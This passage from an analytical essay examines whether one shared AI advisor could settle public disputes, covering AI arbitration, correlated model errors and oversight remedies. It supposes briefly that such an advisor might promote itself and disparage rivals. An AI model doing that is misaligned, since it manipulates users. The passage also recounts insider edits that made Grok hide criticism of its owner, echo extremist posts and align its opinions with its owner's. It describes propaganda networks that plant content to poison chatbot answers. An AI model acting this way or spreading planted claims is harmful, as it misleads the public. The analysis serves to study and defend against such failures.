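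Lazar and Manuali's most important objection is that the losing side can see how a vote count led to a result, but not how a language model did. The losers can't inspect the model's procedure, may get a different result by running it again, and can't be sure that nobody manipulated it with a cleverly worded input. Lazar and Manuali conclude that a procedure for settling conflicts of interest has to be simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and that language models may never qualify.

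Better technology could meet part of this objection. Signed records like those from the trusted-hardware prototype would show that nobody had swapped the model or the question, but a losing party would still not know why the model had decided against it. Lazar and Manuali also hold AI to a higher standard than people. They argue that human officials can answer for their mistakes and that different officials' biases tend to cancel out, while one model's bias can affect every decision it is used for.

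*Who Checks the Fact Checkers* raises a related objection to using AI as a central authority on facts. It warns against overconfidence in any fallible source, whether an AI or a panel of experts, and favours AI that supports open argument between people. If an advisor ended public arguments, people would lose one way of discovering that it was wrong.

### Advice to an assembly that keeps the vote

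Much of this criticism concerns AI systems that make decisions, and a shared advisor need not make any. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions but welcome them in the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information and argue. They mention the debunking experiments as a promising example. Their position would allow an advisor that answered citizens' questions about a vaccine, provided it was reliable enough.

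Špecián would bring AI closer to power by having it replace the human experts who advise an assembly of several hundred elected representatives. After consulting the AI, the members would debate and then vote, with no AI taking part in either. Each member could question the AI privately, at any hour and in plain language, instead of relying on a written report or a single hearing. During the debate, members would have to give reasons for their claims, which should expose many false statements and hidden value judgements. Špecián expects the remaining errors to cancel out in the vote, because different members will have received different bad advice.

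That last step works poorly for a shared advisor. If all members consult the same system and it is wrong about the vaccine, many of them will make the same mistake, and counting their votes will not correct it. Špecián's proposed safeguards would help more. The assembly could have its own models trained under rules it had approved, compare several independent models, and require each piece of advice to come with a dissenting opinion. For the vaccine, the dissenting opinion might include the same estimate of 10 cases in a million, with the added point that most would occur in young men.

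The assembly can also lose some of its independence even if it keeps the vote. Shulman wants "HonestGPT" to publish its estimates so that voters will blame politicians who ignore them. The better this works, the less freely a representative can reject the advice, even though no law requires following it. Some of that pressure is welcome, because a politician who denies a well-supported finding ought to lose support. It becomes a problem when voters treat a recommendation for a mandate as part of the finding.

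Defenders of an advisor can also say that anyone who dislikes it is free to stop using it. This reply works well for a chatbot, but a nurse who stopped consulting the AI would still have to obey a mandate based on its findings. Leaving also defeats the advisor's purpose, since it can settle disputes only among people who keep using it.

Špecián's strongest reply is that human experts are open to most of the same objections. They misremember facts, overstate their confidence, protect their professions and depend on people with a stake in the answer. They also bring their own values to their advice, and few representatives can check what they say. A parliament that relies on an unelected expert committee to judge whether a vaccine is safe can hardly reject an AI merely because it isn't elected.

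The comparison favours human experts on accountability, however. A minister can dismiss the head of a medicines agency, a court can order the agency to explain a decision, and a scientist who hides a conflict of interest can lose their career. These arrangements make it more acceptable for unelected experts to influence public decisions. A government could set up similar ones for an AI, with a named official who answers for its findings, a right of appeal and a regular vote on whether to keep it. The AI would then resemble existing expert bodies in both its legitimacy and its weaknesses.

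### Agreeing in advance to accept a ruling

People can also give someone authority over them by agreeing to it. Raz illustrates preemption with an arbitrator whom two people ask to settle their dispute, and businesses have begun to make a similar agreement involving AI. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) opened an "AI arbitrator" to parties in construction disputes. According to Mayer Brown (2025), this was the first time a major arbitration institution had used an AI tool to generate awards (arbitrators' rulings).

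AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator handles only two-party disputes that can be decided from documents, without a hearing. AAA-ICDR trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* explains that both parties have to choose the system; otherwise, the case follows the traditional procedure. The AI drafts an award from the parties' submissions. A human arbitrator then reviews, challenges and edits the draft, and signs the final version.

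The appeal of AI arbitration is speed and lower cost. AAA-ICDR's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025) reports that in early tests the arbitrator resolved disputes 20 to 25 percent faster and cut costs by at least 35 percent. Akin's *International Arbitration* projects a larger gain in speed, with a typical small case taking 30 to 45 days instead of the usual 60 to 75.

Strictly speaking, these parties agree to be ruled by a human arbitrator, not an AI. AAA-ICDR insists that every award belongs to the arbitrator, who has to find and correct the AI's mistakes. This meets Sparrow's demand that a person accept responsibility, but how much that responsibility means depends on how often the arbitrator changes the draft. An arbitrator who approved nearly every draft unread would be responsible for decisions the AI had effectively made.

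The parties' consent is convincing because they know what the dispute is about, the stakes are limited, they can refuse without losing their case, and they choose the procedure before they know who will win. The loser then has to pay because they agreed to the procedure, even if the award is mistaken. So consent can give a ruling an authority that accuracy alone would not.

But people who consent to be bound by a ruling can comply without believing it is correct. A builder who loses in arbitration can pay the award and remain certain that the wall was sound. Two parties who accept an AI's ruling may therefore settle their dispute and still disagree about the facts as much as before. That is enough for arbitration, and it may be enough for a treaty, but it would not give a divided public the common view of the world that advocates of a shared advisor hope for.

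A public cannot consent the way two companies can. Millions of people would never all agree, and those who refused could not use a separate procedure, because a country can't both have a vaccine mandate and not have one. Parliament could vote to adopt the advisor, but citizens who opposed it would be bound by majority rule, not by their own agreement. The philosopher David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government merely by staying in its territory, comparing them to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Continuing to live in a country that uses an AI advisor would be no better evidence of consent.

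Estlund suggests that refusing consent to an authority sometimes has no effect. After a plane crash, a flight attendant who tells an unhurt passenger to help the injured has authority over that passenger, because refusing would be wrong. An AI coordinating a response to an epidemic might have authority for the same reason, if it were clearly the best available guide and delay would cost lives. But in an ordinary political dispute, people also disagree about whether it would be wrong to reject the AI.

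States are better placed to consent, because there are few of them, they have lawyers and they already make agreements of this kind. In the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, India and Pakistan agreed that a neutral expert could settle certain technical disputes over their shared rivers. In 2007 the neutral expert, a Swiss engineer, ruled that India had to change parts of its design for the Baglihar dam but could continue the project. Both governments accepted the decision, although they had been enemies for sixty years. They had agreed to the procedure decades before anyone knew which of them a ruling on the dam would favour.

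Two governments could give the same narrow role to an AI that inspects records of training runs, if each also had a way to challenge its errors. Either government could still withdraw its consent. In April 2025, for example, after gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir, India announced that it was holding the Indus treaty in abeyance.

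## What happens when everyone relies on one source

A mistake by an AI that everyone consults could affect every country on the same day, whereas a mistake by the neutral expert who ruled on the Baglihar dam would have affected one dam.

Suppose 100 district health officers must each judge whether a new disease is dangerous, and each asks an advisor that is right 90 percent of the time. If they ask 100 unrelated advisors, about 10 officers will be wrong about any given disease, and the other 90 can point it out. If they all ask the same advisor, they will all be right about nine diseases in ten and all wrong about the tenth. The average number of wrong answers is the same, but when the shared advisor is wrong, no officer has a different answer that could alert the others to the mistake.

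Correlated errors are mistakes that people or systems make together because they share a source, training data or a method. Shulman proposes that rival camps build their own systems and compare answers, but this protects against correlated errors only if the systems make different mistakes.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose people consult five advisors, each wrong 10 percent of the time, and go with the majority. If the advisors' mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be wrong in only about 0.9 percent of cases. Now suppose that in 8 percent of cases something misleads all five at once, such as a flawed study that they all rely on. If each advisor is still wrong 10 percent of the time overall, they make few other mistakes, and the majority is wrong in about 8 percent of cases, only a fifth less often than a single advisor.

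The shared mistakes also change what unanimous agreement means. In the earlier example, Ben gave a claim a 20 percent chance of being true before consulting anyone.

| Advisors | Majority wrong | Ben's belief if all say "true" | Cases with at least one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 69% | none |
| Five with unrelated errors | 0.9% | over 99.9% | 41% |
| Five that are all wrong together in 8% of cases | 8% | 72% | 10% |

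If five opinions tend to be wrong together, their agreement should therefore sway Ben hardly more than one opinion would. If he doesn't know that they tend to be wrong together, he will become almost certain based on what is really a single opinion.

Adding more advisors would not solve the problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when a common hidden factor influences every model's errors, a majority vote has a nonzero minimum error rate, however many models vote. If each model is wrong 10 percent of the time, the paper's formula gives a minimum of about 3.5 percent when the hidden correlation is 0.5, and 7.6 percent when it is 0.8.

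### How often current models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models also shared many errors with accurate models from other companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain a little of this, since good models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

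Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then applied a formula from survey statistics,

*effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)*

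where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, though independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their unanimous answers were wrong 9 percent of the time. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Groups of human annotators were worth about twice as many independent votes as the models.

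Many of these sentences were ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" were reasonable readings that most annotators did not choose. But the panel was again worth about two votes when Kohli gave it a different task with definite answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) similarly found that five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations.

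Newer tests suggest the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the vote did not show which one.

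Agreement between rival systems is better evidence against cheating than against honest error. If an American model and a Chinese model both conclude that an AI race would end in disaster, neither government is likely to have rigged the result, because it would have had to rig both models. But both models could have picked up the same mistake from the same books. For the same reason, the agreement between Grok and Perplexity on clear verdicts does not by itself show that either is right.

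Demsas observes in The Argument that when chatbots are wrong, they tend to err towards mainstream opinion rather than the fringe. This makes their errors less alarming but harder to notice, because most sources a user might check will contain the same mistake. In Shulman's pandemic example, a model that leaned towards the common view might have given every government the answer that a vaccine was years away.

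Using one AI to examine another does not solve this either. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that they overrated the weaker ones, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. A grader also marks down a better model for being right where the grader is wrong. A government whose own AI was weaker than the advisor could therefore fail an advisor that deserved to pass.

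### Following the public answer too closely

So far the officers have believed what they heard. In practice each would also have local evidence, such as hospital admissions in the district, and could combine it with the advisor's public estimate. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, show why people in this position may give the public estimate too much weight even if they reason perfectly.

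The reason is that people often want to match one another as well as to be right. An officer who closes the schools while every neighbouring district keeps them open will take the blame if the disease proves mild. Each officer knows that the others have seen the advisor's estimate but not the local figures, so the estimate is a better guide to what the others will do. The others are reasoning the same way, which makes the estimate a better guide still. In Morris and Shin's model,

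*weight on the public estimate = P / (P + (1 − r) × L)*

where P and L are the precision of the public and local evidence and r, between 0 and 1, is how much people care about matching others. Doubling the precision of a source halves its average squared error.

Suppose the two sources are equally precise, the advisor predicts that 10 percent of people will fall ill, and local evidence points to 20 percent. The best estimate is 15 percent. If r is 0.75, the officer gives the advisor's public estimate a weight of 80 percent instead of 50, and prepares for 12 percent. The next table shows the average squared error of such officers' decisions, scaled so that the error with no public estimate is 1.

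| Precision of the public estimate, relative to local evidence | Error with the weights officers choose | Error with the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| No public estimate | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One eighth | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| One half | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Equal | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Four times | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The officers do worse with a poor public estimate than with none, but a good one helps them a great deal. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that readers had misread the result as a case against openness. In this model, making public information more precise can do harm only if that information is less than one eighth as precise as what each person knows privately. A public source as precise as the private ones is always better than none.

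Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted both points in a reply under the same title. A good AI advisor would probably pass Svensson's test easily, since on most subjects it would know far more than any single user. But they added that a public source has to meet a higher standard when people care more about matching one another, and that the original model assumes public and private errors are unrelated. If the officers' local experts have read the same flawed study as the advisor, their evidence is a weaker check on the advisor than it appears.

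A country's total response also matters. If 100 officers each order vaccines from local evidence alone, some order too many and others too few, and the mistakes largely cancel out in the national total. But an error in the public estimate pushes every order in the same direction. Morris and Shin point out that someone who cares about the average decision would therefore want people to rely much more on their private information. Svensson's reply is about the accuracy of individual decisions, so it does not resolve this problem.

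Heavy use of the advisor can also lead people to collect less local evidence. An officer who will give hospital figures a weight of only 20 percent has less reason to pay for collecting them. Morris and colleagues describe a related danger for central banks, which use markets as a source of information about the economy while also shaping what investors expect. The better a bank is at persuading investors, the more the markets reflect only the bank's own opinion. A chatbot that searches the web could have the same problem once many of the pages it finds repeat its earlier answers.

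### Agreement that comes too soon

If everyone acts on the current best answer, nobody gathers the evidence that might overturn it. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) uses computer simulations to show that a scientific community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results.

Suppose a new treatment cures 60 percent of patients and the old one cures 50 percent, but nobody yet knows the new treatment's cure rate. Ten clinics each try it on ten patients, and a clinic abandons it if fewer than half recover. If the clinics work alone, each has about a 17 percent chance of abandoning the better treatment through bad luck, but the chance that all ten do so is negligible. Some will continue using it, and the others can learn from their results later. If the clinics instead pool their first results and decide together, the chance of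 abandoning it falls below 2 percent, but if that happens, every clinic stops using it and no further results arrive to correct the mistake.

This protection slows the separate clinics down and means worse treatment for some patients. Zollman found a robust trade-off between reliability and speed, and found that limiting communication helps only in some contexts. If the new treatment were much better than the old one, an unlucky run of results would seldom hide the difference. The danger is greatest when the options are close, because early results can then easily favor the wrong one.

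A shared advisor resembles the pooled clinics because it can give the whole research community the same conclusion at once. But it can avoid the trap by giving separate advice on what to believe and what to test. It could tell every clinic that the old treatment is probably better and still advise a few to continue the trial. For this to work, its operators would have to reward it for what the community eventually learns as well as for how many patients recover this month.

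### What went wrong with Grok

Besides honest mistakes, another danger is that the people who run a shared source can change what it tells everyone. In 2025, people at xAI repeatedly changed what Grok told the public by editing a few lines of its instructions.

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), Grok's responses showed that it had been instructed to ignore sources that named Elon Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said an employee had made the change without Musk's involvement, and the company reversed it.

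At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions again. That day Grok answered questions about baseball, video games and the streaming service Max with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had promoted. When a user asked why, Grok replied that its creators had instructed it to address the topic, Space Daily reported. xAI took nearly two days to explain publicly. According to Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics was 'unauthorized'* (2025), xAI said the change broke company policy and had bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, add checks on employees and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

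The July failure was worse. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added published instructions telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, it also updated other code that Grok used. The next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X.

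Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that the update had accidentally restored old instructions. One told Grok to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and another told it to reflect the post's tone. xAI said these made Grok echo extremist posts instead of refusing to engage with them. In Skeptical Science, Hausfather instead blames the published line about political incorrectness, because internet text that describes itself as politically incorrect is often racist or antisemitic. Outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed, but both explanations attribute the behavior to a few sentences in Grok's instructions.

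If Grok had been the world's only trusted source, the May incident would probably have been the least harmful, because its answers were obviously out of place. Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist who tested Grok that day, thought someone had meant the response to appear much less often and had made a mistake. If it had appeared only when people asked about South Africa, most would have had no reason to suspect anything.

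The February change came closer to that. It hid criticism of the owner on one narrow question, and users found it partly because Grok's instructions appeared when they asked for its reasoning. If a newer model had shown less of its reasoning, users might not have found the change. With only one authority, they would also have had no rival chatbot whose different answer might have made them suspicious.

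Grok's failure in July shows how much a brief fault could matter if everyone relied on one AI. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in 2026, according to The Argument. If each asked one question a week, a 16-hour failure would affect about 86 million answers. Grok's old instructions also made it reinforce whatever views it found in a thread. A sole authority with the same fault would have told each side that it was right.

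An owner's views can influence an AI without any instruction. According to an xAI statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Grok 4 sometimes responded to requests for its opinion by searching for what Musk or xAI had said and trying to match it. Governments can apply pressure too. In 2025 the White House issued an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and a company that wants government contracts has reason to consider what answers officials want from its model.

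### Falsehoods left for chatbots to find

People outside the company can also influence an advisor by changing the text it draws on. In 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a group of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), this "Pravda network" published more than 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more to get them into AI training data than to reach human readers. An early audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses.

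Results since then vary with the questions and models. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news more than 28 percent of the time. But *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia, and handled them better than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

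Chatbots seem most vulnerable to propaganda on subjects that reliable sources have written little about. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such subjects. Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 percent of its answers, and Mistral did so in 71 percent. These are not typical error rates, because the researchers chose subjects with gaps in news coverage. Still, the two models come from rival companies on different continents, and both failed because searches on these subjects returned mostly propagandists' pages.

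Other cases show how planted stories get past a model's defences. InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) describes a study in which the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported the claims, another 31 percent used them without naming their source, and 52 percent refuted them. Demos warns that propagandists put false material on respectable-looking sites so that a chatbot's search will treat it as reliable.

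Debunking a falsehood does not always stop chatbots from repeating it. In March 2026, Armenian fact-checkers exposed fake videos in which foreign rock stars criticised the country's prime minister. Months later, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan asked four chatbots, in three languages, whether internationally renowned artists had criticised him (*How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, 2026). The chatbots said yes in 11 of 24 answers. One named a real musician, though the journalists could find no such criticism from him.

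The more people trust one advisor, the more a propagandist gains by deceiving it. Someone who wants to mislead the world now has to get false claims past many editors, researchers and search engines. If everyone relied on one AI, a few hundred misleading pages on an obscure subject might be enough. People would most often ask about such subjects early in a crisis, before reliable reports existed.

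Filtering out unreliable sources helps, but someone has to decide which ones to exclude. The developers of TildeOpen remove Russian state propaganda from their training data, including material from sites under EU sanctions. Global Disinformation Index suggests excluding sites on a regularly updated list. Either measure would probably make answers more accurate, but the Russian government would be unlikely to accept an advisor that excluded its sources on its opponents' authority.

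### Remedies and what they cost

Having several independently built AI advisors would make it easier to notice when one of them had failed, as Grok did in July. To catch honest mistakes as well, they would have to differ in more than their owners, for example by learning from different data, searching different sources and using different methods. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation between the nine models' errors would make them worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2.

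The drawback of independent advisors is that they disagree more often. In the earlier example, dissent was about four times as common when the five advisors' errors were unrelated. A party that disliked the majority's answer could usually wait for a question on which some advisor agreed with it. Governments could limit this by agreeing in advance to follow the majority, but they would then have to decide which systems' answers to count.

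Adding competitors later may be hard. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns of "trust lock-in", in which an early, mediocre tool wins so many users that better ones can't displace it. The tool might make this worse by recommending itself and talking down its rivals.

**Published instructions and change logs.** xAI's decision in May to publish Grok's instructions did not prevent the July failure, but it let The Verge report the new line about political incorrectness on 7 July, a day before the worst posts. A log of every change, naming who approved it, would have made the February and May edits harder to hide. The log would need to cover all the code that can add instructions, since by xAI's account the harmful lines in July came from an update to other code. It should also cover training, which can change answers without changing the instructions.

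Openness would give opponents something to argue about. Every change to the wording would help some side, or seem to, and the loser of a dispute could blame a recent edit. An advisor that never changed would avoid this problem, but its mistakes would remain.

Anyone should be able to challenge an AI's answer and have someone other than the AI's maker review it. Corrections also have to reach the people who received the wrong answer. This is easier for a chatbot than for a newspaper because the chatbot's operator can record who asked, though these records create a privacy risk.

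The right to appeal delays agreement, because nobody can treat an answer as settled while a challenge is pending. A government that gains from delay could challenge every answer. Deadlines and fees would discourage this, but they would also discourage a small organisation that had found a real mistake.

The advisor needs human experts who keep gathering new evidence, as Factnameh did for Grok during the second Iran war, and who can tell when the advisor is wrong. Forethought worries that people who rely on AI may gradually lose the ability to reason critically for themselves. A health service could guard against this by having some doctors diagnose patients before seeing the AI's diagnosis, and by continuing to pay for local data even when the advisor seems to make it unnecessary.

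This means paying for many answers twice, once from the advisor and once from experts, and the experts will sometimes contradict the advisor in public. If the advisor is as good as its supporters hope, the experts will often be wrong in these cases. But if people never hear experts disagree with the advisor, they cannot tell whether the experts are checking its answers or copying them.

Some tools help people judge a claim without telling them whether it is true. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes several. One would show a speaker's record on a subject. Another would break a document into claims, trace each through its citations to the original data, and look for sources that only cite one another. A reader could then see that a story on 190 websites came from one source.

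These tools reduce the danger of a shared mistake because each reader still has to reach a conclusion. Their designers can still make mistakes in deciding what counts as evidence and which warnings to display, but readers have a better chance of finding them. The tools also weaken consensus more than any of the other remedies, because Ann and Ben could examine the same chain of sources and remain far apart. Two governments with such a tool might stop arguing about what the evidence is, but they would still have to negotiate over how worried to be.
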